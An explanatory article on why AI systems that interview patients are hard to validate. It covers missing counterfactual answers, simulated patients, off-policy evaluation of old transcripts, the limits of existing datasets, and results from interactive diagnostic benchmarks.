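# Validating AI Systems That Interview Patients: Why Medical History-Taking Is Hard to Test

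## What an AI medical interviewer does and what validating one means

An AI medical interviewer is a program, now usually a large language model, that questions a patient about symptoms and turns the answers into a list of possible diagnoses, advice on how soon to seek care, or a summary for a doctor. Doctors call this questioning history-taking, and it covers symptoms, past illnesses, medicines and circumstances. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) cites studies from 1975 to 2000 which estimated that the history alone provides the basis for 75 to 80% of diagnoses. Many people already describe their symptoms to general-purpose chatbots. Testing whether an AI interviewer is fit for patients is harder than testing most medical software, because the information it gets depends on the questions it asks.

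In this invented consultation, the advice depends on the answer to one question. A 46-year-old woman tells an AI interviewer by chat that she has had a terrible headache since breakfast, feels sick and finds that light hurts her eyes. She had migraines in her twenties. Her symptoms so far fit another migraine, and the obvious advice is to take painkillers, rest in a dark room and call her doctor if the pain has not lifted by tomorrow. The interviewer then asks how quickly the headache came on. She replies that it started while she was filling the kettle and became the worst pain of her life within a minute, so the advice changes to going to an emergency department at once.

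Doctors call a severe headache that peaks this fast a thunderclap headache. NICE, which writes clinical guidelines for the health service in England, lists it as a red flag for subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed over the surface of the brain, and tells clinicians outside hospital who suspect one to refer the patient to an emergency department immediately. Nothing the woman volunteered could have shown whether she had a migraine or a haemorrhage. Nausea and sensitivity to light are common in migraine, but NICE lists both as signs of haemorrhage too. According to *Other primary headaches*, a clinical review, the important feature for diagnosis is the speed of onset, not the severity, and a third of patients with a haemorrhage arrive with only a headache.

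Her answer does not prove a haemorrhage. In NICE's *Rationale and impact*, the guideline committee estimates that around 10% of people with thunderclap headache have one; most have something else, such as migraine. But her answer did change her differential diagnosis, the ranked list of conditions that could explain the symptoms. Haemorrhage rose from a remote possibility to one that a doctor must exclude, though migraine may still rank higher. Her answer had a larger effect on the disposition, the advised course of action, which can range from self-care to calling an ambulance.

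If the interviewer had never asked the question, an expert reading the transcript might notice the omission but could not know what the patient would have said. That unknown reply is called a counterfactual answer. Doctors' notes have the same gap. In *Headache in the Neurological Emergency Department*, Rimmele, Janke and colleagues (2022) reviewed the notes on 1,020 headache patients at a German university hospital and found none that recorded whether the headache was a thunderclap. They could not tell whether the doctors had failed to ask or had asked, heard "no" and written nothing down.

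### History-taking as a sequence

The kettle consultation follows a pattern that Arthur Elstein and other psychologists described in the 1970s. They had observed doctors and students thinking aloud while interviewing patient actors, people trained to portray a scripted case consistently. As Schmidt and Mamede recount in *How cognitive psychology changed the face of medical education research* (2020), doctors form one or a few hypotheses early in the encounter and then gather information to confirm or refute them. The interviewer forms the first hypotheses from the opening complaint and chooses a question that would tell them apart. The answer makes some hypotheses more likely and others less likely, and it may add a new one. The interviewer uses the revised list to choose the next question, and repeats the process until ready to stop and commit to an output.

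Willis (2026), in *Information theory and diagnostic reasoning in primary care*, quantifies the revision by treating the differential diagnosis as a probability distribution in which condition *i* has probability *pᵢ*. Its entropy, *H* = −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*, measures the remaining uncertainty in bits. Entropy is zero when one diagnosis is certain and rises as more become plausible. Four equally likely diagnoses give 2 bits. If a finding raises one of them to 0.70 and leaves the others at 0.10 each, entropy falls to 1.36 bits, an information gain of 0.64 bits. On this account, the best next question is the one with the largest expected gain. Patients do not always volunteer the decisive fact. In another of Willis's examples, a woman with a six-month cough does not mention that exercise and cold air make it worse until her doctor asks what changes it, because she had never made the connection.

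The headache example shows a limit of the rule. Suppose the probability of haemorrhage was 1% before the question (an invented figure) and NICE's 10% after the reply. Counting only haemorrhage against everything else, entropy rises from 0.08 to 0.47 bits. The reply makes the diagnosis less certain but makes it much clearer what the woman should do. A question cannot increase entropy on average across all possible replies, but a single reply can, and here that reply is the one that matters. Willis accepts that information theory does not determine how to manage a patient. An interviewer that chose questions only to reduce uncertainty about the diagnosis might rank this one low, since most people with a headache would say that it built up slowly.

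AI interviewers go through much the same steps. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), by Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, tests AMIE, a research system from Google that works in five phases. First, it establishes the main complaint. Second, it takes the history, basing each question on its current hypotheses and the gaps in its information rather than on a script. Third, it tries to distinguish between the remaining hypotheses and gives the patient a summary to correct. Fourth, it presents possible diagnoses. Fifth, it answers the patient's questions, sometimes revising its assessment.

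Deciding when to stop asking questions is a clinical decision. With one question fewer, the woman with the kettle would have gone to lie down. *HerHealthGPT* (2026) describes a chatbot for women's reproductive health that has an explicit guard against stopping too early. Before the chatbot concludes, the software checks whether one more answer could trigger a more serious warning sign, and whether the patient has given fewer than three answers while an informative question remains. Its designers say that such controls do not guarantee clinical correctness.

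The research on doctors also found that experts and students used the same method, but the experts had better hypotheses. An orderly manner of questioning is therefore weak evidence of competence. Success on one case did not predict success on another, even within one specialty, so a tester can infer little about how an interviewer handles chest pain from a good result on headaches. AI interviewers may be more consistent across cases than people are, but a tester would have to demonstrate that.

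### Three uses

The same interview can serve different purposes, depending on who acts on its output, and evidence that is good enough for one purpose may be nearly useless for another.

The most cautious use is to collect a history for a clinician who then sees the patient. In Brodeur and colleagues' study, patients typed to AMIE up to five days before an appointment, and their clinician received the transcript and a summary. *DiagLink* (2026) describes a similar arrangement, in which patients check and amend the summary before submitting it and physicians make the diagnosis. The clinician can ask again about a thunderclap headache, but may not think to after reading a tidy account of migraine, so the AI and the clinician need to be tested together. Evidence for this use has to show that the summary is faithful and complete, and that clinicians do at least as well with it as without it.

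Advising patients on urgency is a different job. *HerHealthGPT* gives one of four recommendations: emergency care, same-day urgent care, a routine appointment, or self-care. The advice can be right even if the diagnosis is wrong; the woman with the kettle should go to hospital whether or not she has a bleed. Validating the advice means measuring how often the system tells patients with emergencies to stay at home, how often it sends patients with trivial complaints to hospital, and whether patients do as it advises. Missed emergencies are the more dangerous error and the harder one to measure, because emergencies are rare among people who type symptoms into a phone. If one in a thousand users with headaches had a haemorrhage, a study of a thousand such users would include about one case, and a correct answer in that case would be very little evidence that the system reliably catches haemorrhages.

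The most demanding use is diagnosis without a clinician. *SymptomAI*, by Breda and colleagues, comes nearest to this. It randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users with symptoms of their own to five versions of an AI interviewer that gave them possible diagnoses directly. The participants had consented to take part in research, and they could and did see doctors as well. A product that worked alone would have no clinician to catch its mistakes, so its makers would need to show its accuracy against a reference diagnosis (the one scorers treat as correct), what patients did with the result, and how they fared.

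Graham, Auger and colleagues make a similar distinction in *Towards safe clinical conversational artificial intelligence*, based on the clinician's role. A clinician "in the loop" approves each output, one "on the loop" oversees a partly automated system and steps in where necessary, and one "off the loop" does neither. They expect the criteria for good performance to be specific to the task and its context. When they wrote, in spring 2026, no product built on a language model was approved to take histories interactively and diagnose.

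These roles can overlap in practice. AMIE prepared patients for an appointment, but it also told them what might be wrong, framed as possibilities to raise with their doctor.

### Validation, realism and predictive validity

Regulators already tie validation to use. IMDRF (2017), a forum of medical device regulators from several countries, asks whether medical software's output has a valid association with the condition in question, whether the software processes its input correctly, and whether using the output achieves the intended purpose in the target population. It calls the last of these clinical validation. British law, as quoted in the government guidance *Crafting an intended purpose*, defines the intended purpose as the use that the manufacturer states on the label, in the instructions or in promotional material. Validating an AI interviewer therefore means showing that it achieves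 its stated purpose, without unacceptable harm, for the patients and in the setting that its maker names. Good evidence that a system works as a note-taker for doctors does not validate it as an unsupervised adviser, even if the code is identical.

IMDRF's question about processing takes the input as given. This is reasonable for a program that reads X-rays, since the image is the same whatever the program does, but an interviewer has to get its input by questioning a person. A static test gives the system all the case information at once, usually in a vignette, a written description of a patient's case with an agreed answer. It therefore tests the system's reasoning but not its questioning. An interactive test makes the system ask questions, so it needs somebody or something to reply. Where real patients are unavailable, testers use stand-ins: patient actors; patient simulators, which are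 language models instructed to answer as a patient with a given case; or role-playing participants, untrained members of the public who act as if a vignette had happened to them.

Realism, the degree to which a stand-in's answers look to a judge like those of a real patient, is fairly easy to measure, but it is not enough to judge a stand-in by. Simulators can score well on it. In Hosseinpourkhoshkbari, Muttreja and Huang's *Can You Spot the Virtual Patient (VP)?* (2026), judges did worse than chance at recognising a language model's answers. *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* (2026) compares simulators with patient actors instead of real patients, because privacy rules make real patients' conversations hard to obtain.

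Validation needs predictive validity, the degree to which scores obtained with stand-ins forecast scores with real patients. Measuring it requires testing the same interviewers with both. A realistic simulator can still lack predictive validity. Suppose a simulated headache patient says in her first message that the pain came on within a minute. Judges would find this realistic, since some real patients do say so. But an interviewer that never asks about onset will then do as well as one that always asks, so the test misses the difference it was meant to detect. *PSI-Bench* (2026), a test of simulated patients with depression, cites related evidence that over-cooperative simulated users may inflate a system's scores. Conversely, an unrealistic simulator that reveals each fact only when asked might still rank interviewers correctly.

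Tests with simulators can also rank systems correctly without showing how well each one performs with patients. If three systems scored 90, 80 and 70% with simulators and 60, 50 and 40% with patients, the simulator scores would correctly identify the best system but badly mislead anyone deciding whether to release it.

### The argument

The case for caution about AI interviewers rests on five premises.

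1. The information an interviewer obtains depends on the questions it asks.
2. Recorded consultations lack the answers to questions that nobody asked.
3. Stand-ins for patients may answer differently from patients.
4. Studies with real patients have mostly been small, selective and closely supervised, and a much larger one relies on participants' own reports of their diagnoses.
5. The right answer is often uncertain even afterwards.

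Conclusion: good results short of a trial suited to the stated use do not establish that an AI interviewer is safe to deploy.

The conclusion is about what the evidence can establish, so it could be true even if every current system is safe and some are safer than the care patients now get. Premises 1 and 2 follow from what an interview is, and better models will not change them. Premise 4 describes research in late 2026, and a single large study with sound reference diagnoses could make it out of date. The premise already needs its second clause because of *SymptomAI*, in which 1,228 of the 13,917 participants reported a diagnosis from a clinician.

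The argument depends mostly on premise 3, which says only that stand-ins *may* differ. If somebody showed that scores with simulators or actors reliably predict scores with patients, for a given use and a given kind of patient, then cheap tests could provide much of the evidence a trial would, and the conclusion would be much weaker. Premise 5 is a problem for trials too. In Brodeur and colleagues' study, no diagnostic test had confirmed the final diagnosis for 52 of the 98 patients analysed. A trial that scores an interviewer against diagnoses like these treats the doctors' mistakes as correct answers, which is a reason to measure what happened to the patients as well.

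## Why recorded consultations cannot test a new interviewer

Premise 2 holds that recorded consultations lack the answers to questions that nobody asked. In a large archive, other consultations might fill some of these gaps, since one doctor may have asked how a headache began where another forgot. Statisticians have a method built on this idea that works for some problems, but with interviews it runs out of usable data very quickly, and the existing archives are small or patchy.

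### One path through the interview

Let *hₜ* stand for the conversation before turn *t*. The interviewer asks question *qₜ* with probability π(*qₜ* | *hₜ*), where π is its policy, the rule that assigns a probability to every possible question in every situation. The patient then gives answer *aₜ* with probability P(*aₜ* | *z*, *qₜ*, *hₜ*), where *z* covers everything relevant about the patient, including her illness, what she remembers of it and how she talks. The question and answer both become part of *hₜ₊₁*. The interviewer's final output earns a score *R*, say 1 for the right disposition and 0 for a wrong one. An interviewer's quality is its average *R* over the patients it will serve.

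A patient's answer depends on the earlier conversation as well as on the question. A woman who has just answered three questions about her old migraines may describe today's headache as another migraine. If the interviewer had first asked about the start of today's headache, she might have mentioned that she was at the kettle when it began.

A transcript records only one of the ways a consultation could have gone. With 20 sensible questions available at each of ten turns, there are about 10 trillion possible sequences of questions, before counting the different answers a patient might give.

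Testers can still replay a transcript to a new system. In *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026) cut conversations between emergency nurses and patients at five points and had six language models assign an urgency level at each. Like a static test, this doesn't test the model's own questioning. A tester could also ask the model for its next question and compare it with the nurse's, but that measures similarity to the nurse, so a better question would score lower.

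### Reweighting old transcripts

Statisticians use a method called off-policy evaluation to estimate how a new decision-maker would have scored, based on records of an old one's decisions. The method gives more weight to recorded decisions that resemble what the new one would have done.

For a given patient, the probability of a whole transcript is the product, over all turns, of the probability of each question and the probability of each answer. Divide that product for the new interviewer by the same product for the old one. The answer terms appear in both and cancel, which leaves the weight

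*w* = ∏ₜ π_new(*qₜ* | *hₜ*) / π_old(*qₜ* | *hₜ*)

The new interviewer's estimated score is the average of *w* × *R* over all the transcripts. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) set out the same formula for treatment decisions in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* and note that it gives the correct value given enough data. The formula is appealing because the cancellation means the tester needs no theory of how patients answer.

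Suppose that at one turn in a consultation, doctors ask a headache patient about onset 20% of the time, and the new interviewer would do so 80% of the time. A transcript in which the doctor asked about onset counts as four transcripts (0.8 / 0.2). One in which the doctor asked something else counts as a quarter of a transcript (0.2 / 0.8), if the doctors and the new interviewer divide their other questions in the same proportions. If no doctor ever asked about onset at that turn, the calculation would divide by zero, and no number of such transcripts would help.

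The formula also needs the probability that the doctor would ask each question, which nobody knows. A transcript shows which question the doctor asked but not how likely the doctor was to ask another. Almost every conversation is unique after a few turns, so a tester cannot estimate these probabilities by counting what doctors did in the same situation. *Case-based off-policy policy evaluation using prototype learning* (2021) treats current clinical practice as an unknown policy that must be estimated from data, and *Towards Automatic Evaluation of Dialog Systems* (2021) points out that such an estimate requires a model of human behaviour. Small errors in that model multiply across turns, so if the estimated probability of the doctor's question is 20% too low at each of ten turns, the weight is more than nine times too large.

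Doctors also act on things that transcripts don't record. A GP who smells alcohol asks about drinking, so the patients who get that question differ from those who don't. Gottesman and colleagues explain that researchers cannot verify from statistics alone that a dataset includes every factor that influenced both a decision and its outcome.

Logs from an AI interviewer look more promising, since its developers could save the probabilities. But Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, observe that free text from a language model is a sample, not an explicit distribution that off-policy evaluation could use. They instead restricted their model to 25 combinations of drug and fluid doses. An interviewer has no such fixed list of questions. "How fast did it come on?" and "Was it sudden?" are different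 strings with different probabilities, so a tester would have to group questions by meaning. Grouping undermines the cancellation, because patients respond to wording and manner as well as meaning. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) cites a study in which people chatting with dermatologists posing as a chatbot sent more messages and answered more questions than people chatting with language models.

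### How fast the data run out

Suppose a tester somehow had the probabilities, and the new interviewer always asked the same question in the same situation. That question would have a probability of 1 and every other question 0, so a single mismatch would give a transcript a weight of zero. If the interviewer agreed with the recorded question 70% of the time at each turn, the chance of agreeing ten times in a row would be 0.7¹⁰, or 2.8%. Matos, Buege and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,053 real conversations between patients and chatbots, a large collection for this field, in *The complexities of patient-centred conversational artificial intelligence*. If each conversation had ten questions, about 58 would be usable.

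| Agreement on each question | 5 questions | 10 questions | 20 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1,212 | 716 | 250 |
| 70% | 345 | 58 | 2 |
| 50% | 64 | 2 | fewer than 1 |

*Expected number of usable transcripts out of 2,053.*

The agreement rates are invented, and 70% is probably too high for two interviewers choosing freely among dozens of questions. The top row also shows that the method works best when the new interviewer hardly differs from the old one, which is when a new test is least needed.

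Gottesman and colleagues found the same drop in matching records in real data. They evaluated a computer-generated policy for treating sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Every four hours, the policy chose one of 25 combinations of fluids and drugs. Of 3,855 test patients, an average of only 25 had received the recommended treatment at every step. Even a policy that always chose the doctors' most common action matched the treatment of only 167 patients.

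The 25 remaining patients were also unusual. They had stayed in intensive care for an average of 3.7 four-hour intervals, compared with 13 for all patients, because a shorter stay involves fewer decisions on which the policy and the doctors could differ. One estimator ranked a policy of never giving fluids or drugs above all the others, because the only patients who matched it were those whose doctors had thought them well enough to go without. An AI interviewer that stopped after two questions would benefit in the same way. The matching transcripts would come from consultations that a doctor had ended after two questions, most of them presumably simple, so the interviewer would look accurate and quick.

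Language models usually choose their words with some randomness, so few weights would be exactly zero, but a handful of transcripts can still carry nearly all the weight. Statisticians measure this with the effective sample size, (Σ*w*)² / Σ*w*², which equals the number of records when all weights are equal and falls towards 1 as one record dominates. In *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026), an evaluation of drug treatment after stroke, 44,894 patients had an effective sample size of 93.6, or 0.21% of the total. The paper cites 10% as a common threshold for a reliable estimate. According to *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025), even a high effective sample size does not guarantee that the old records cover the situations the new system would encounter most often.

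Researchers can reduce the problem in several ways, but each has a drawback. Capping the largest weights makes the estimate steadier but biases it. Scoring one turn at a time avoids multiplying weights across a whole conversation. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025), the nearest real attempt on a health chatbot, used this second method. It evaluated which tool and which style a coaching chatbot chose at each turn, and few of its weights were large enough to need capping. However, it makes no claim about the value of whole conversations, which matters in history-taking because the benefit of a question often appears several turns later.

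Another approach is to learn a formula that predicts the eventual score of any question in any situation. Such formulas go wrong where there are no data. *Dialogue Evaluation with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) warns that actions missing from the records tend to receive arbitrarily high estimates. Gottesman and colleagues saw a similar failure in medicine when their algorithm recommended minimal treatment for the sickest patients, because those treated aggressively often died and hardly any had gone untreated. A tester could also train a model of the patient on the transcripts and have the new interviewer question it, but that model would be a patient simulator, which has its own problems.

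Most evaluations of language models avoid this problem. As *Causal Judge Evaluation* explains, generating text is cheap, so a tester can run the new model and spend the money on grading. An AI interviewer's next question is just as cheap to generate, but an old transcript cannot show how the patient would have answered it.

### What the existing datasets contain

Hospital records are plentiful. MIMIC, the best-known collection open to researchers, comes from a single hospital in Boston. *MIMIC-IV-Note* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2023) describes 331,794 discharge summaries from 145,915 patients, all of which can be linked to the rest of the hospital record, including later test results and diagnoses. The emergency department collection covers 425,087 visits between 2011 and 2019, according to Brown University. Neither collection records conversations between doctors and patients. A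 discharge summary is written afterwards by a doctor who already has a diagnosis in mind.

Consultation notes leave out or change some of what patients say. Hardy, Usher-Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Agreement between patient's description of abdominal symptoms of possible upper gastrointestinal cancer*, compared videos of 28 British GP consultations with the GPs' typed notes. They found 67 places where the notes omitted or altered what the patient had described and 43 where the two agreed. One GP accurately recorded a patient's statement that her stools had been looser for about six weeks. GPs were less accurate with vague phrases, long explanations and broad hand gestures, and they almost always wrote down "pain" but often left out "discomfort". The sample was small and nearly all white British, and the researchers could not tell how much the omissions mattered clinically. But the notes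 are less reliable for patients who struggle to describe their symptoms, and good questioning matters most for these patients.

DDXPlus, a freely available dataset of synthetic cases, contains about 1.3 million patients covering 49 conditions, and each patient has a list of symptoms and past illnesses. A program generated all of a patient's answers together, so unlike a recorded consultation, each case has an answer to every question on the dataset's list, and the correct condition is known. But doing well on DDXPlus shows only that a system can question a medical knowledge base, because the cases have no answers to questions outside the list and the patients do not talk.

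Acted consultations do provide dialogue. *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* used 21 English transcripts of respiratory cases, with 1,095 pairs of turns between clinicians and patient actors. In emergency care, *TriageSim* (2026) sorts earlier dialogue datasets into acted, expert-written and simulated. Srirag and colleagues used 425 simulated conversations and 50 that two clinicians wrote, because large collections of real triage conversations were unavailable. Each case has a diagnosis or urgency level attached, but no real patient who could later turn out to have something else. Like any other transcript, an acted one also lacks answers to questions the clinician didn't ask, and the tester would have to call the actor back to get them.

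Online text consultations offer large numbers of real patients. MedDialog, a 2020 dataset compiled from public consultation websites, contains about 3.4 million conversations in Chinese and 260,000 in English. The English ones average two messages, so typically a patient writes a paragraph and a doctor replies, with hardly any history-taking. The only diagnosis is the doctor's opinion, and nobody followed up the patients to check it.

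Recordings of real consultations come closest to what a tester wants. *The 'One in a Million' study* (Jepson, Salisbury and colleagues, 2017) describes an archive of 327 recordings, nearly all on video, made with 23 GPs in the west of England. The archive includes transcripts and, for most patients, related entries from their medical records over the next three months. Many diagnoses would be made in that time, but a slow cancer might not be. All the patients were adults who spoke fluent English and consulted on their own behalf, so the archive excludes parents worried about a child, people with dementia and anyone who needs an interpreter. Only 97 of the consultations included a new problem, according to *Ideas, concerns, expectations, and effects on life (ICEE) in GP consultations*, and an AI interviewer would mostly face new problems. Neurological complaints of any kind came up in 21 consultations,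 so an archive this size probably doesn't include a patient like the woman with the kettle. In the United States, *The Observer Repository* has over 100 recorded primary care visits at the University of Pennsylvania, with diagnostic data attached.

Logs of patients talking to chatbots are the newest source, and the only one in which the interviewer is an AI system. But many of the conversations are not interviews. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) analyses 1,192 messages that patients sent to a chatbot in connection with 956 medical visits, and 81.5% of the conversations consisted of one message and one reply. The *SymptomAI* study collected thousands of interviews, but few are linked to a clinician's diagnosis.

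### Privacy and licences

These shortages are hard to fix by publishing more transcripts. Many patients are willing to share their data. In One in a Million, 79% of those eligible agreed to take part, and about 90% of the participants let other researchers use their data. But each new use needs approval from a health service ethics committee and a university data committee. Penn Medicine's *Overview of the OBSERVER Project* attributes the lack of shared archives of clinic recordings to the difficulty of removing identities from video and the cost of storing it, and predicts that software that blurs faces and deletes names will help.

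Removing identifying details from patient records can also remove clinical information. The MIMIC notes replace each identifying detail with three underscores, and they follow an American privacy rule that counts exact dates as identifying. A note that gave the date a headache began may therefore no longer show how long it had lasted.

MIMIC's licence restricts what testers can do with the records. PhysioNet, the repository that distributes them, requires each user to complete training and sign an agreement that forbids sharing access with anyone else and allows only scientific research. Srirag and colleagues read the agreement as a ban on redistributing conversations derived from the records, so they released case numbers and settings from which other approved researchers can regenerate the dialogues. Since language models rarely produce the same text twice, a second team may test on different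 conversations. PhysioNet's *Guidelines for creating datasets and models from MIMIC* (2024) do allow researchers to share derived datasets through PhysioNet itself, under the same agreement as the originals, but the licence rules out publishing them openly.

It also limits which interviewers a tester can try. PhysioNet's *Use of MIMIC Data with Large Language Models and Online Services* (2025) forbids sending the data to outside services that retain it, and strongly recommends models that run on the researcher's own machines. The most capable commercial models run on their makers' servers, so a tester who wants to question one about MIMIC patients must first confirm that the service does not keep the exchange, train on it or let employees read it.

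### Can a full record supply the missing answers?

A developer could object that the patient's medical record can supply answers missing from the transcript. The transcript may not show whether she has had her gallbladder out, but her record does. A language model given the whole record can play the patient and answer questions that the original doctor never asked. *PCQC* (2026), a method for training medical chatbots, takes this approach. At each point in a practice conversation, the chatbot proposes several questions and a simulated patient with access to the full case answers all of them. Only one exchange becomes part of the conversation, and the others show what the chatbot would have learned by asking something else.

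The objection holds for some questions. Clinicians routinely record past operations, long-term medicines, allergies, age and earlier test results. These are lasting facts that were true whether or not anyone asked about them that day. A test built on them can fairly reward an interviewer for finding out that a patient takes blood thinners.

Only the patient knows how quickly her headache came on, so the record includes it only if she is asked or volunteers it and somebody writes it down. It was missing from all the headache notes that Rimmele and colleagues reviewed. If an interviewer asks a simulated patient built from one of those records about onset, any answer distorts the test. If the simulated patient treats missing information as "no", a patient with a haemorrhage will report a gradual headache, and an interviewer that asks about onset will do worse than one that doesn't. If it says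 it doesn't know, the interviewer gains nothing from asking the right question. If it invents an answer to fit the final diagnosis, every haemorrhage starts suddenly, and the test loses the atypical cases that mislead doctors.

*GPAGENTBENCH-2K* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) turns 2,428 real GP records into interactive cases. Its software extracts only findings that the record states, leaves the rest blank, and reports an examination or test as unavailable if the GP never did it. This avoids fabrication, but it favours interviewers that think like the original GP, because only the GP's questions have answers. An interviewer that asks a better question gets no answer, and it has only ten turns per episode. Two senior physicians also removed cases in which the evidence could not confirm the GP's diagnosis. This makes the diagnoses more trustworthy, but the cases less representative of GP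 patients, many of whom leave without a firm diagnosis.

Even a complete record would contain facts about a patient, but not how she would answer a particular question. A patient whose notes list a heart attack in 2015 may say "no" when asked whether she has any medical problems, because she considers the heart attack dealt with, but "yes" when asked whether she has ever been in hospital. In the notation above, the record contains part of *z*, while a test needs *aₜ*, which depends on the wording of the question and on what came before it.

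### What an adequate dataset would contain

A dataset that could test a new interviewer would contain consultations with real patients who bring new, undiagnosed problems to the setting where the system will work. It would include children, carers and people who speak the local language poorly. It would contain every exchange word for word, along with the information the interviewer had beforehand. Researchers would follow each patient until tests or later events established a diagnosis, rather than rely on the interviewer's opinion. They would need thousands of patients and would deliberately recruit emergency cases. Patients would consent in advance to the reuse of their data, and outside testers would be able to run commercial models on it.

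The interviewer that collected the data would also have to vary its questions on purpose. Suppose that at two points in each conversation, an AI interviewer chose at random among three clinically acceptable questions and recorded the probability of each choice. A new version that always asked the same question at each of those points, and was otherwise identical, would match about one transcript in nine, or 1,100 out of 10,000. Its weights would be exact because nobody would have to estimate how likely a doctor was to ask each question. This would make off-policy evaluation practical for small changes to an existing system, which is roughly how Gottesman and colleagues recommend using it.

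After each interview, a clinician could ask the patient a fixed list of important questions, such as how the pain began, whether or not the AI had already asked them. This would recover some of the counterfactual answers, but the earlier conversation would influence the replies, and patients would tire of a long list. A silent trial, in which a system runs on live cases without anyone seeing its output, would recover none, because the system could not ask the patient anything. Testing an interviewer whose questions went beyond both the list and the random variations would still require someone to answer those questions.

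## What changes when a benchmark makes the system ask

Most medical benchmarks for language models are static tests. Since 2024, researchers have turned many of them into interactive tests by having a second language model play the patient. Scores usually fall when the system has to question the patient, but how far they fall and why depend heavily on how the test is built.

### From vignette to conversation

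One exam question describes a 55-year-old man in intensive care who suddenly develops blisters on his trunk and arms. *An evaluation framework for clinical use of large language models* (Johri, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) turns cases like this into an interactive test called CRAFT-MD, which uses three language models. One plays the patient, answering questions in everyday language based on the case description. The model under test doesn't see the description and has to ask about symptoms, past illnesses, medicines and family history until it is confident of a diagnosis. A third model judges whether that diagnosis matches the disease in the answer key. Medical experts then check some of the conversations for invented facts, simulated patients who talk like doctors, and grading mistakes.

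A simulated patient given the whole case may volunteer facts that nobody asked for, so later designs control the release of information more tightly. *Strong Reasoning Isn't Enough* (2026) breaks each case into single facts. The patient can use at most two of them in a reply, and expresses uncertainty if the question matches none. *DIPSY* (Shin, Kang and colleagues, 2026), a test of psychiatric interviews, first identifies which item in the patient's hidden profile a question is about, then passes only that item to the model that writes the reply. A question about sleep therefore cannot bring out a fact about panic attacks. Other benchmarks let the system being tested do more than ask questions. AgentClinic, first released in 2024, also lets it request examinations and tests.

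The system under test decides when to stop asking questions, usually within a limit, such as 20 turns in DIPSY. CRAFT-MD's instruction to continue until confident works only if a model's confidence is a reliable guide to its accuracy. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), chatbots read one message containing all the relevant facts, chose an urgency level and rated their confidence. They reported high confidence 95.6% of the time, including in all 23 cases where they underestimated an emergency.

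### CRAFT-MD

The four models in CRAFT-MD are long out of date, but the study's design is still useful because it presented the same 2,000 cases in several ways. Of these, 1,800 came from questions for the American medical licensing exam and 200 were skin cases. Each model diagnosed from the full vignette, from a live conversation, from a one-paragraph summary of what the patient had revealed in that conversation, and from the patient's opening complaint alone. CRAFT-MD tested each version with four answer options and again with none.

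| Model | Full vignette | Summarised conversation | Live conversation | Opening complaint only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 82.0 / 48.6 | 66.9 / 27.2 | 62.7 / 26.4 | 52.0 / 13.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 65.7 / 37.5 | 50.7 / 17.4 | 46.7 / 16.9 | 43.5 / 12.3 |
| Mistral-v2-7b | 63.7 / 22.2 | 51.3 / 5.6 | 42.6 / 6.6 | 44.8 / 5.6 |
| LLaMA-2-7b | 39.5 / 16.9 | 33.5 / 8.1 | 31.9 / 6.6 | 30.4 / 6.5 |

*Percentage of correct diagnoses in CRAFT-MD, with four answer options / without options.*

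Every model did worse in conversation than with the vignette. With answer options, GPT-4 lost 19.3 percentage points. If it had gathered the right facts but lost track of them over many messages, a summary of the conversation should have restored its score. The summary restored only 4.2 points, so most of the loss probably came from facts that never came up. Without options, the summary made almost no difference to GPT-4's score. *MeDxAgent* (2026) suggests that summaries help because language models learn medicine mostly from clinical notes and exam-style cases, and from few transcripts of conversations.

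The interviewer had not been told to look for some of the missing facts. Exam vignettes often include a doctor's examination findings, and the blister case mentions that the blisters stayed intact under light pressure but broke under firmer pressure. A model that kept to its four topics would have had no reason to ask about this, so part of the gap reflects the test's instructions rather than the model's skill at questioning.

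The answer options also helped the models a great deal. GPT-4 chose the right option 52% of the time from the opening complaint alone, but when it had to name the disease itself, it was right 13.3% of the time. The scores without options are more relevant because doctors don't get four options to choose from. On those scores, GPT-4's accuracy fell by nearly half when it had to question the patient.

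### The gap in 2026

Newer models still show the gap. *Hx2Dx* (2026), released in November, contains 1,000 cases derived from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, each with a matching static version. It tested small and large models, both open and commercial. All of them performed strongly when given the complete case but lost accuracy when they had to obtain the history, examination findings and test results themselves.

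Chen and colleagues measured a smaller loss of accuracy in GPAGENTBENCH-2K, their benchmark built from GP records. They tested 16 models on 485 of its 2,428 cases. Making the models ask for the history instead of reading it reduced diagnostic accuracy by an average of 4.1 points. Making them choose tests as well reduced it by another 7.0 points. Accuracy fell for every model, including GPT-5.4, one of the strongest at the time.

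The two tests hide different amounts of information, so the difference between 19 points in CRAFT-MD and 4 points here is not evidence of progress. The average GP case has 4.9 symptoms, and the patient mentions 2.2 of them in the opening complaint, leaving 2.7 for the interviewer to find. When Chen and colleagues first made the models ask questions, they still supplied the examination findings and test results. Changing what the patient says first can make the gap large or small for the same model.

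*TeleMedBench* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer flagship models, including GPT-6-Astra, Gemini-4-Argon and Claude-Fable-5.1. The benchmark has 996 cases: 579 from medical journals and teaching materials, and 417 from real online consultations in China. In the main comparison of 12 model families, the best system passed only 23.4% of the 579 cases. This figure measures more than diagnostic accuracy, because passing required sound clinical decisions, good communication and correct use of software tools in the same consultation. Claude-Opus-5, at its highest reasoning setting, made an acceptable diagnosis in 79% of cases but passed only 4% overall, largely because its clinical notes broke the required format.

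TeleMedBench has no static version, so it cannot show how much these models lose by having to ask. In its results, models that asked very little tended to diagnose badly. GPT-6-Luna covered an average of 8.5 question points per case and passed on diagnosis in 39% of cases, while Claude-Opus-5 covered 24.2 points. But the models differ in more than how many questions they ask. GPT-6-Astra passed on diagnosis in 67% of cases with an average of 13.5 points, and Gemini-3.8-Flash did slightly better with about the same number.

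### How the interviews fail

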